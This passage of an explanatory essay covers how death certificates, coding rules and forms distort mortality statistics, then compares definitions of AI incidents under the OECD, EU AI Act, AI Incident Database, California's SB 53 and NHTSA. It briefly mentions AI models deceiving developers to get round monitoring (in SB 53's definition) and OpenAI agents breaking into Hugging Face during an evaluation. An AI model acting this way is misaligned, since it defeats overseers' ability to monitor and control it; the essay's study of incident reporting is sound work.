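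Norway moved from paper to electronic certificates during those years. Garbage codes made up 25.6% of underlying causes on paper certificates and 20.1% on electronic ones, a difference that remained after adjustment for age, sex and place of death. The electronic form prompts the doctor for a more specific diagnosis if they enter only an ill-defined one. Most of the improvement over time was in the milder classes, 3 and 4, which fell from 11.4% of deaths in 2018 to 7.8% in 2023. Classes 1 and 2 fell only from 14.2% to 13.7%. A prompt can remind a doctor to specify the kind of stroke, but it helps little if the doctor doesn't know why the patient died.

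The Norwegian form also shows a menu of suggested diagnoses as the doctor types, which is close to what WHO warns against. Forthun and colleagues did not compare the certificates with medical records, so some of the extra precision could be false.

The problem is larger in poorer countries. *Improving quality of medical certification of causes of death in health facilities* (Nyondo, Msigwa and colleagues, 2021) found that only 52% of medically certified deaths in Tanzania from 2014 to 2018 had a cause that health planners could use. *Assessing the policy utility of routine mortality statistics* (Adair, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 52% of deaths worldwide in 2019 had a medically certified cause and 42% had a usable one. These estimates are higher than WHO's for 2023, probably because they also draw on national reports and use data from any year between 2015 and 2019.

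### Specific but wrong

A doctor can also name a specific disease, put it in the right place and still be wrong. Nobody can detect this error from the certificate alone. Autopsies would be the best check, but they are expensive and rare, and the deaths that coroners investigate are not typical. Even in Norway, pathologists examined only 8.4% of the dead. Researchers therefore usually compare certificates with medical records.

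*Systematic review of statistics on causes of deaths in hospitals* (Rampatige, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2014) found 29 suitable studies of this kind. In those that compared causes using the ICD's three-character codes, 25% to 62% of deaths had the wrong code.

One of the studies, from Colombo, Sri Lanka, covered 602 deaths. The reviewers attributed 127 of them to ischaemic heart disease, but the official register listed only 54 of those under that cause, with 22 under diabetes and 17 under other heart diseases. The register also listed 35 deaths under ischaemic heart disease that the reviewers attributed to other causes, which brought its total to 89. Because the errors partly cancelled out, the total was less wrong than the individual records.

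Medical records are an imperfect standard too. Only ten of the 29 studies assessed the quality of the records, and nine did not describe the reviewers' qualifications. If a doctor made the wrong diagnosis while the patient was alive, a reviewer who reads that doctor's notes may repeat it.

New York City's death certificates had the opposite problem from Colombo's, recording too many heart deaths. Agarwal, Norton and colleagues (2010), in *Overreporting of Deaths From Coronary Heart Disease in New York City Hospitals*, compared certificates from 2003 with medical records. For people aged 35 to 74 who died in hospital, the certificates showed about 1.5 times as many coronary deaths as the records supported. An earlier study of four other parts of the United States, using the same definition of a coronary death, found a ratio of 0.9. Heart disease is presumably no harder to diagnose in New York,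 so local habits in completing certificates probably explain much of the difference.

### Why doctors write causes they don't believe

In most American teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in specialist training) fill in the death certificates. *Survey of New York City Resident Physicians on Cause-of-Death Reporting, 2010* (Wexelman, Eden and Rose, 2013) collected anonymous responses from 521 residents. Of those who answered the question, 48.6% said they had written a diagnosis they believed was not the true cause of death. Among residents who had completed at least 11 certificates in three years, the figure was 58.4%, so practice alone does not seem to solve the problem.

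The residents who had given a wrong cause could choose more than one reason. The most common, chosen by 76.8%, was that the system would not accept the correct cause. Hospital admitting office staff had told 40.5% to put something else, and the medical examiner (the official who investigates deaths) had told 30.7% to do so. About a quarter had not known why the patient died and had made their best guess, and 17.8% had written something that would be "easily accepted". Most said cardiovascular disease was the usual substitute.

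70% of residents said they had been unable to enter septic shock. The city's health department attributed this to a misunderstanding, according to *Improving Quality of Cause-of-Death Reporting in New York City* (Madsen and Begier, 2013). In 2008 the department had added automatic checks to the electronic system to prevent vague causes. If a doctor entered septic shock alone, the system required the condition behind it, such as a urinary infection. Doctors took this to mean that septic shock was forbidden, and some replaced a vague but true answer with a specific false one, which is worse because a coder has no reason to doubt it. The department later let doctors override the check.

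Lack of training made such misunderstandings more likely. Only 39.8% of residents had received any training in death certification from their residency programme, and only 20.8% knew that they could write "probable" or "undetermined". Just 2.9% had ever corrected a certificate when new results arrived. The city had made an online course mandatory in January 2010, but when residents were surveyed that May and June, only 21.5% said anyone had directed them to it.

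Incentives also contribute to errors. Hospital staff want the form finished on time, and a doctor who writes "heart disease" for an elderly patient is unlikely to be questioned about it. Some families want to keep certain diagnoses off the certificate.

On average, only 19% of the residents in each participating programme answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The survey also counted a resident who had given a wrong cause once the same as one who did it every week, so 48.6% is not an estimate of how many certificates were wrong.

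### Retraining eight New York hospitals

In 2009 the health department chose eight hospitals that had attributed at least 60% of their deaths in the previous year to heart disease. It held a conference call with senior staff at each, reviewed how the hospital processed certificates, and compared a sample of certificates with medical records. It then gave a 45-minute training session, usually to between 30 and 100 people, using some of the hospital's own mistakes as examples.

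Madsen, Thihalolipavan and colleagues (2012), in *An Intervention to Improve Cause-of-Death Reporting*, report the results:

| | January–June 2009 (before) | January–June 2010 (after) | January–June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from heart disease, eight hospitals | 68.8% | 32.4% | 33.7% |
| Deaths from heart disease, other hospitals | 26.6% | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| Conditions per certificate, eight hospitals | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

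This is a very large effect for a phone call and a 45-minute talk. The department picked hospitals with extreme figures, which often move back towards the average on their own, but the share of deaths attributed to heart disease at these hospitals had stayed between 60% and 71% for a decade. Most of the improvement lasted, although at one hospital the share rose from 25.9% back to 39.5% within a year.

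The change also raised the share of deaths attributed to cancer at the eight hospitals from 11% to 16%, according to *Impact of a Hospital-Level Intervention to Reduce Heart Disease Overreporting* (Al-Samarrai, Madsen and colleagues, 2013). Cancer overtook heart disease as the leading recorded cause of death among people aged 35 to 74. Nothing suggests that the patients had changed much, so the earlier figures would have misled anyone deciding which disease to tackle first.

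It is less certain that the new certificates were right. The department lacked the resources to check them against medical records, and relied partly on the fact that, before the training, more detailed certificates had tended to be more accurate. The share of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia rose from 4% to 11%, and Al-Samarrai and colleagues warn that some doctors may have swapped one intermediate cause for another. A separate investigation of the city's deaths in January 2010 had found that 40% of those reported as influenza or pneumonia were due to something else.

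Tanzania combined training with new procedures and electronic data entry in the Iringa region. Nyondo and colleagues found that the share of certified deaths with a usable cause rose from 48% to 65% within a year. The study had no comparison region, so other changes may have contributed to the rise, and some of the usable causes may have been wrong.

### Overdoses with no drug named

Some American death certificates attribute a death to a drug overdose without naming the drug, so the coder can't count the overdose as an opioid death. Official figures showed 33,091 drug deaths involving opioids in 2015. Ruhm (2018), in *Corrected US opioid-involved drug poisoning deaths and mortality rates*, estimated which drugs were involved when the certificate named none, and arrived at about 39,999. His corrected opioid counts were 20–35% higher than the reported ones in every year from 1999 to 2015.

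Correcting for the missing drug names also made the rise in deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids between 1999 and 2015 larger by 3,228 deaths a year. But if certificates miss the same share of deaths every year, the number missed rises as an epidemic grows, while the percentage growth stays the same. Ruhm found that percentage growth was sometimes slower after the correction. In another study, reported by the medical news site MDedge, he found that official data understated the rise in heroin deaths from 2008 to 2014 by about 18%, while growth in opioid deaths overall was similar with or without the correction. Pennsylvania and Indiana were among the states with the largest underestimates for heroin, which matters because federal programmes often target the states that appear worst affected.

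All such corrections rely on assumptions about certificates that lack the relevant information. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* describes a simpler method, from Buchanich and colleagues, which assumes that opioids were involved in the same share of a state's unintentional overdoses each year whether or not the certificate named a drug. Under this assumption, about 70,000 opioid deaths could have gone uncounted between 1999 and 2015. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, certifiers were more likely to leave out the drug when it was not an opioid.

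Certifiers have since become more specific. Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad (2026), in *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths*, report that the share of overdose certificates naming a drug or class of drugs rose from 87.7% in 2017 to 96.0% in 2023. They warn that deaths involving a drug could appear to rise just because certifiers name it more often. Recorded fentanyl deaths rose from 27,542 to 73,297 over the same period. About 8,700 overdose certificates in 2017 named no drug or class, but even if all those deaths had involved fentanyl, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

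## How forms, rules and single-cause counting distort mortality statistics

National mortality figures can mislead even when every doctor makes the right diagnosis and fills in the certificate correctly. The figures also depend on which of the reported causes statisticians count, on selection rules that change between editions of the ICD, and on the questions on the form. For some deaths, the certifier cannot see the cause that matters most, or works for an institution with an interest in which cause is recorded.

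### Diabetes and sepsis in single-cause tables

Diabetes damages the heart, kidneys and blood vessels over many years, so people who have it often die of something else, such as a heart attack. If the doctor lists diabetes in Part 2 as a contributing factor, a single-cause table usually leaves it out. According to the US government's *National Diabetes Statistics Report*, diabetes was the underlying cause of about 103,000 deaths in 2021, but it appeared on about 399,000 certificates, nearly four times as many.

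The lower number omits patients who would not have had a heart attack without diabetes, and the higher one includes some whose diabetes made no difference, so neither is a count of the people diabetes killed. Deaths from high blood pressure are similarly hard to count, because the condition is very common among old people and does most of its harm through heart disease and strokes.

Sepsis drops out of single-cause tables because it usually comes in the middle of the chain, after an infection or injury, so a coder who follows the rules records the burst appendix or infected wound instead. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality* (Rudd et al., 2020) used all the causes on death records and estimated that sepsis played a part in 11 million deaths in 2017, about a fifth of the world's total. A health ministry that read only the single-cause table would see little reason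 to train nurses to recognise sepsis, although early treatment can save a patient whatever started the infection.

The usual remedy is to publish a count of every mention of a disease next to the count of underlying causes. This takes little extra work if the statistics office has kept the codes for all the conditions. But a count of mentions depends on how many conditions doctors list. The New York training led doctors to list more conditions per certificate, so mentions of many diseases would have risen without any change in the patients.

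### Pneumonia under two editions of the rules

The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for deaths from 1999 onwards. The new edition had about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000, and some of the rules for selecting the underlying cause were different. Statisticians at the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which compiles the country's death figures, wanted to know how much of any change in 1999 would come from the switch itself. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, therefore took 1,852,671 certificates from 1996, 80% of that year's deaths, and compared the underlying cause under the old edition with the one under the new. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

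comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means that the switch left the total unchanged. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia together was 0.6982, so the new edition attributed about 30% fewer deaths to them. The ratio for influenza alone was 1.0088, so nearly all the reclassified deaths had been attributed to pneumonia.

The main reason was a change to the rule that is now step SP6. Under this rule, the coder switches from the provisional choice to another condition on the certificate if that condition obviously caused it. ICD-9 had a similar rule, but ICD-10 treats pneumonia as an obvious consequence of many more conditions, including heart disease, strokes and cancer. It also allows more time between an injury and the death. If a patient died of pneumonia six weeks after a fall, and the doctor put the fall in Part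 2, a coder using ICD-9 would have counted the death under pneumonia, because the rule covered only injuries less than four weeks old. A coder using ICD-10 would choose the fall.

Other causes also gained or lost deaths:

| Cause | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions |
| Falls | 0.8409 | Coders no longer assume that an unexplained fracture came from a fall |
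| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Coders ignore "cardiac arrest" if the certificate has a more definite cause |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths gained from pneumonia roughly offset those lost to HIV and other categories |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Coders prefer it to pneumonia, and now count septic shock with it |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Coders accept looser wording, such as "Alzheimer's dementia" |

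A ratio near 1 can conceal large changes. The cancer total hardly changed, but many deaths moved into or out of it. The heart disease total fell by a small percentage, which came to 8,841 deaths.

If a doctor wrote "fracture" and gave no external cause, ICD-9 grouped the death with falls. ICD-10 puts it under exposure to an unspecified factor, the vague code that also turned up in Norway. The new rule is easier to defend because the doctor never mentioned a fall, but it is less informative. A safety planner who didn't know about the change might have mistaken the 16% drop in recorded American fall deaths for a real improvement in home safety.

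To correct for the switch, a statistician multiplies the old figure by the ratio. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Massachusetts Deaths 1999* gives the example of the state's 2,897 influenza and pneumonia deaths in 1998. Multiplying them by 0.6982 gives 2,023, the number to compare with the 1999 total.

The correction has limits. The coding software rejected about a fifth of the certificates, which included maternal deaths and deaths from complications of surgery, and staff had recoded only a few by hand when Anderson and colleagues published their results. Too few of these deaths had been coded to calculate ratios for those causes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which includes NCHS, also warns that a ratio for the whole population may not suit a particular age group, race or sex.

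Ratios can also go out of date. Doctors wrote phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often each year, and certificates with these phrases counted as Alzheimer's disease only under the new edition. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the ratio, which was 1.55 for 1996, would have been at least 1.69 for 1998 and might have reached 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

Counting every condition mentioned on a certificate would have avoided part of the problem. The wider rule for pneumonia changed which condition coders selected, but doctors had still written "pneumonia" on the same certificates. Counting every mention would not have helped with Alzheimer's disease, where the same words received a different code. When the people who run an AI incident database change their categories, they could also code a year's incidents under both the old and new categories, provided they have kept the original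 reports.

### The pregnancy checkbox

American statistics used to miss many maternal deaths because doctors did not note on the death certificate that the woman was pregnant or had been recently. The standard certificate introduced in 2003 has a checkbox for pregnancy at the time of death or in the year before it. CDC's *Maternal Mortality Data* explains that the checkbox revealed deaths that statisticians might otherwise have missed, but that certifiers also ticked it by mistake.

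Some of the mistakes were obvious. Elsevier's press release *Good News* (2024) reports that certifiers recorded 147 women aged 85 or over who died in 2013 as pregnant at death or in the year before. The medical director of Louisiana's maternal mortality review committee told NPR's *How bad is maternal mortality in the U.S.?* (2024) that it was very common to find the pregnancy box ticked for a 70-year-old man.

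Even a low error rate matters here because maternal deaths are rare. Suppose 100,000 women of childbearing age die in a year, 600 of them from maternal causes, and doctors wrongly tick the box for 0.5% of the others. If coders accept every tick, the mistakes add 497 false maternal deaths to the 600 real ones, an increase of 83%. A box for AI involvement on a general accident form would have the same weakness while such accidents are rare.

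States adopted the new certificate at different times between 2003 and 2017. Each adoption added to the national count of maternal deaths, so changes to a form looked like a steady rise in maternal mortality. *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends* (Rossen, Womack and colleagues, 2020) explains that NCHS had reported no national rate since 2007 because of this staggered adoption. According to the Elsevier release, NCHS eventually concluded that the checkbox accounted for the whole increase between 2003 and 2017.

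NCHS brought in new procedures for deaths from 2018 onwards, which correct mistaken ticks for women aged 45 or over. Hoyert (2026), in *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024*, gives the official figures since then:

| Year | Maternal deaths | Deaths per 100,000 live births |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 658 | 17.4 |
| 2019 | 754 | 20.1 |
| 2020 | 861 | 23.8 |
| 2021 | 1,205 | 32.9 |
| 2022 | 817 | 22.3 |
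| 2023 | 669 | 18.6 |
| 2024 | 649 | 17.9 |

K.S. Joseph, an epidemiologist at the University of British Columbia, suspected that the figures were still too high. In a reanalysis published in March 2024, Joseph and colleagues disregarded the box and counted a death as maternal only if the doctor had written a pregnancy-related cause somewhere among the causes of death. This gave a rate of 10.4 per 100,000 births for 2018–2021, almost the same as for 1999–2002.

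NPR compared the 10.4 with the official rate for 2021 alone, which was 32.9. NYU Langone's *Maternal death rates may be overestimated* gives the official rate for all four years as 23.6, still more than twice the 10.4.

Joseph and colleagues had other evidence that the box was adding deaths that weren't maternal. Recorded maternal deaths among women with cancer had risen 46-fold, and most of these women probably happened to be pregnant. The official definition excludes such deaths because it requires the pregnancy to have caused the fatal condition or made it worse. Certificates that counted as maternal only because of the box were also much more likely to list a single cause, which suggests doctors had filled them in hastily.

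The CDC replied that the researchers' method was known to produce "a substantial undercount of maternal mortality". A spokesperson also objected that the study gave no evidence of the size of any overcount, according to *CDC responds to maternal death rate study, refutes claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Both sides accepted that the checkbox affects the count. NCHS experts had themselves criticised an earlier study for ignoring that effect, as *How the false narrative of skyrocketing maternal mortality gained traction* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) describes. They disagreed about what to do with a box that finds real cases but also creates false ones. CDC is right that disregarding the box brings back the old undercount. It could even make the undercount worse, because a doctor who has ticked the box may see no need to write the pregnancy down again as a cause. The true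 rate for 2018–2021 probably lies between 10.4 and 23.6.

Because states added the pregnancy checkbox in different years, a later study could separate its effect from changes in women's health. Brown University's *U.S. maternal deaths doubled during COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports that the checkbox accounted for a very large part of the earlier increase. The adjusted maternal death rate stayed between 6.8 and 10.2 for two decades, then jumped to 18.9 in 2021 and fell back in 2022.

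Joseph and colleagues' average for 2018–2021 hides that jump. The form did not change between 2020 and 2022, so the checkbox is unlikely to explain why the official count of maternal deaths rose by 40% in 2021 and fell by a third in 2022. The Brown researchers linked the rise to infections and disrupted care during the pandemic. People who had learned to distrust the maternal figures could easily have dismissed the rise as another artefact.

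Joseph and colleagues recommended using the pregnancy checkbox only as "a first-step screen", followed by a review of the clinical circumstances, according to Washington Examiner's *Maternal mortality crisis may be greatly overstated by measurement change, study finds*. NCHS has since moved toward this approach. In 2023 it began asking states to verify the checkbox for deaths reported as occurring during pregnancy, and in 2024 it added deaths reported as occurring in the year after pregnancy. To verify it, officials contact the certifier and compare the certificate with other data.

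CDC reports that about 26% of the records states were able to verify in 2024 had an error in the pregnancy checkbox. Many of these errors concerned women aged 45 or over, and the 2018 procedures would have caught them anyway, so the figure does not mean that the official maternal mortality rate was 26% too high. But the checks also found a substantial number of errors among younger women, so part of the fall in the official rate between 2022 and 2023 may come from better checking.

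### Dying with COVID-19 or of it

During the pandemic, governments had to decide whether to count everyone who died with COVID-19 or only those who died of it. In *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*, WHO chose to count only those who died of it, but defined this group broadly. A death is due to COVID-19 if the patient had a probable or confirmed case, died of an illness that fits the disease, and did not fully recover between the illness and death, unless there is a clear alternative cause, such as an injury.

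WHO gives two examples of patients who had COVID-19 when they died but whose deaths count under another cause. One was in a car crash that tore the main artery from the heart, and the other had a heart attack that the doctor judged to be unrelated to the infection. In both cases the doctor may put COVID-19 in Part 2 if it might have made things worse. The doctor has to judge whether COVID-19 led to the death, which is much harder for the heart attack than for the crash.

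WHO also asked countries to report two weekly totals, one for deaths with COVID-19 as the underlying cause and one for deaths with COVID-19 anywhere on the certificate. The gap between them shows how much the count depends on whether it includes all deaths "with" COVID-19 or only deaths "of" it. Because errors in selecting the underlying cause mattered so much, WHO recommended that a person check certificates that mentioned COVID-19, especially if the coder had selected another cause.

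Death certificates take time to process, and the government wanted a daily figure for England. Public Health England, the agency then responsible, therefore matched deaths to positive tests without checking the cause of death. Until August 2020 it set no time limit, so someone who tested positive in March, recovered completely and died in a road crash in July still counted as a COVID-19 death. On 12 August the government limited the count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which reduced the United Kingdom's total from 46,706 to 41,329.

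The new rule was an improvement but still took no account of cause. It counted a patient who died in a crash ten days after a positive test, but not one who died of COVID-19 after 40 days in intensive care. Neither version counted people who had never been tested, and there were many of them in the spring of 2020. A time limit is quick and easy to apply consistently, so it is useful for tracking an epidemic from day to day. It is a poor guide to how many people the disease has killed, and death certificates were better for that purpose.

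### Deaths involving the police

A coder can assign a death to legal intervention, the ICD category for deaths caused by police action, only if the certifier indicates that police were involved. If a medical examiner writes "gunshot wound" and marks the death as a homicide, the coder cannot tell that a police officer fired the gun. WHO's form lists legal intervention as a manner of death, but the standard American certificate does not, so the certifier has to remember to write that police were involved.

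*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019*, published in *The Lancet* in 2021 by researchers from the Global Burden of Disease study, compared the official figures with three independent databases based largely on news reports and public records. The researchers estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018. The official statistics missed about 17,100 of these deaths, or 55.5%, mostly by counting them as other homicides.

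Some of the certifiers had a conflict of interest. American coroners and medical examiners sometimes work within law enforcement agencies, and in many Californian counties the sheriff is also the coroner. Others rely on the police to tell them what happened. The missing deaths do not prove that anyone hid them on purpose, because a certifier might not know that the certificate should mention the police. A new box on the certificate or better instructions would help that certifier, but one under pressure needs an independent employer, which the *Lancet* researchers also recommended.

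In this case, the databases built from news reports were more complete than the official register because journalists usually mentioned the police. The databases probably missed some deaths that nobody reported, but a certifier with a conflict of interest had no control over their contents.

### Hurricane Maria and excess mortality

Under WHO's rules, a coder can trace a death back to a hurricane, as with the patient on the heart pump, but only if the doctor lists the hurricane on the certificate. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, and parts of the island had no electricity for months. If a patient missed dialysis because the clinic had no power, and died weeks later, a doctor might correctly write "kidney failure" without mentioning the storm. The official death toll stayed at 64 until August 2018.

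That month, researchers at George Washington University estimated that there had been 2,975 more deaths than expected between September 2017 and February 2018, about 46 times the official figure. Puerto Rico's government adopted the estimate as its new death toll.

The researchers had measured *excess mortality*, which requires no decision about the cause of any individual death:

excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected without the event

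The observed number comes from the register of all deaths. Statisticians estimate the expected number from earlier years, allowing for the season and for the age and sex of the population. The difference between the two stays the same if a doctor omits the hurricane or records an ill-defined cause, or if the selection rules change. During the pandemic, statisticians could also estimate excess mortality without deciding whether people had died with COVID-19 or of it.

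Estimates of excess deaths are most vulnerable to errors in the expected number. Suppose 12,000 people die in a period when statisticians expected 10,000, giving an excess of 2,000. If the expected number should have been 10,300, the true excess is 1,700. A baseline about 3% too low has therefore made the estimated excess about 18% too high. The baseline was especially difficult to estimate in Puerto Rico because so many people left the island after the storm. A statistician who ignored the departures would have overestimated the population, and so expected too many deaths and found too small an excess.

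Researchers can also measure the observed deaths in different ways. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households instead of using the register. It estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval ran from 793 to 8,498. Many news reports gave only the 4,645 figure. The survey was good evidence that the official toll of 64 was far too low, but it gave only weak support for any specific higher number.

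Even a precise estimate of excess deaths is a net figure. WHO's COVID-19 note says that other causes may add to the excess and that some kinds of death may become less common, as road deaths may when people stay at home. If a pandemic kills 1,000 people and a lockdown prevents 200 road deaths, the excess is 800. An excess of 800 could also come from 500 deaths due to the virus and 300 due to delayed operations, which would call for a different response.

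The method also works only if nearly all deaths are registered and the event's toll is large compared with ordinary variation. Nobody counts all lost databases or all bad financial advice, so an excess caused by AI cannot be calculated for them. Deaths are easier to count, but 50 extra ones would not be noticeable in a country where 10,000 people die in a normal week.

Excess mortality also cannot identify the people who died because of the event. The estimate of 2,975 deaths gave Puerto Rico's government a much better idea of how deadly the hurricane had been. But somebody still had to investigate individual deaths before a family could learn whether the hurricane had killed their relative, or a hospital could learn which patients a generator would have saved.

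## What counts as an AI incident and what the records say about its cause

Since nobody can calculate an excess of AI incidents, the people who record them have to decide case by case whether an AI system had enough to do with a harm for it to count as an incident. Their definitions differ on how close the connection must be and on whether the system must have gone wrong. Most of their records give the cause as one or two labels, whereas a death certificate would give a chain of causes.

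### How close the connection must be

By July 2025 no definition of an AI incident had won general acceptance, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The OECD's is one of the most widely used. It covers any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The word "use" makes this very broad, because it includes harm from software that works as intended, such as a voice-cloning program that a swindler uses to trick someone out of their savings. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard" in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

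The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to", but applies it to "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" rather than to the system's use. The harm must also be more severe, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this wording for companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. It uses what lawyers call a *but-for test*, under which a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it.

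An AI system can cause harm indirectly, through a person's actions. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical scan wrongly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers. On a death certificate, the wrong diagnosis would be an intermediate cause, and the faulty analysis would stay in the chain of causes.

However, the Commission also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors by users, though misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen still counts. Someone therefore has to judge what was foreseeable before deciding whether there is anything to report, and a company that can blame a careless user has a reason to do so. Death statistics, by contrast, include the patient who tripped on the carpet whether or not anyone could have foreseen the trip.

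The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. The AI need not be the sole or main cause, and a criminal may have used it as a tool. But a company's exposure of employee data through ordinary weak access controls does not qualify just because the company was collecting the data for an AI project.

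Near misses qualify only if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. The editors treat it as a near miss if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

The Commission and the database's editors thus apply much the same test. A swindler without a voice cloner might have robbed the same victim in some other way, but not in the same "concrete form", so the AI still counts. The test works reasonably well for deciding which events to include, but it can't determine which cause to record, because several causes usually pass it. At PocketOS, the agent's guess, the stray key and the missing confirmation step would all pass.

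California's SB 53 has a narrower approach. It defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events involving a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced models:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
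- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three require harm, and the law does not include the words "or indirectly". The fourth does not require harm, so a developer may have to report an event that the OECD would call a hazard at most. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the bill set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

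In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the company does not have to decide whether the system caused it. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that NHTSA found many crashes in which the system did so less than a second before impact.

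The order resembles England's count of deaths within 28 days of a positive COVID-19 test. It is quick to apply, and a manufacturer cannot keep a crash off the list by blaming the driver. But the list can include a crash in which another driver hit a self-driving car from behind while it waited at a red light. Someone still has to investigate whether the system contributed to each crash.

### One crash under five sets of rules

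The 2019 Key Largo crash, in which George McGee bent down to look for his phone while Tesla's Autopilot was on, shows how much these differences matter. None of the rules existed then, so the table applies them in hindsight.

| Rules | Connection required | Does the crash count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Development, use or malfunction led to harm, directly or indirectly | Yes, because McGee was using the system and it did not stop the car |
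| AI Incident Database | The harm would probably not have occurred in the same way without the AI | Probably |
| EU AI Act, under the draft guidance | An incident or malfunction led to serious harm, and unexpected user error was not to blame | Uncertain |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | One of four listed events involving a frontier model | No |
| NHTSA's order | The system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash | Yes |

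An editor of the AI Incident Database would have to guess whether McGee would have reached for the phone if he had been steering the car himself. If so, the crash might have happened anyway. The editor only needs to think this unlikely.

The result under the European definition is the hardest to predict. The AI Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-safety laws, so this case only tests the Act's wording. The Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's technical documentation states. If the documentation never stated that the car would stop at an intersection, the failure to stop may not be a malfunction. The Commission's examples also include "unexpected system behaviour", but engineers would expect their system to ignore an intersection it was not built to handle.

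A manufacturer could hardly claim that McGee's inattention was "unexpected". Hoffmann explains that people are bad at passively watching a machine for long periods, and that NHTSA calls the result "automation complacency".

The same road death would therefore appear in some counts and not in others, even though nobody disputes what happened. Most of the difference between the OECD's total and the number of reports under the AI Act would come from how each defines an incident.

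### Which European duties apply now

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must tell national authorities about a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

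Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the Article 73 duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But an amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the duty probably has little practical force until those rules apply.

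The postponement does not cover Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also gave the Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Office will receive serious-incident reports too.

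In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Labels for technical failures

Once an event has qualified as an incident, someone may classify its cause. One of the most careful attempts at this is the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the taxonomy, which is designed for outsiders who have only news reports to go on. The annotator first records the system's purpose (translation, for example), which the reports nearly always mention. The annotator then works out what technology the system probably used, and finally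 infers which technical failures contributed.

Annotators label a failure "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the incident and "potential" if it probably did. They also attach the passage of the report that supports the label and can explain their reasoning. Recording confidence is an improvement on death certificates, where coders ignore a doctor's doubts.

In the first batch of 41 incidents, 51% of all labels were only "potential". The annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, so they rarely named just one cause, even when they considered only the technology.

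To infer the cause of a new incident, the annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and technology and considers the causes that others gave them. This is sensible when the reports give little detail, but it lets errors spread, a problem that coders of death certificates do not face. A wrong guess about one face-recognition failure can influence the labels for the next ten, and their agreement will then look like evidence that the guess was right.

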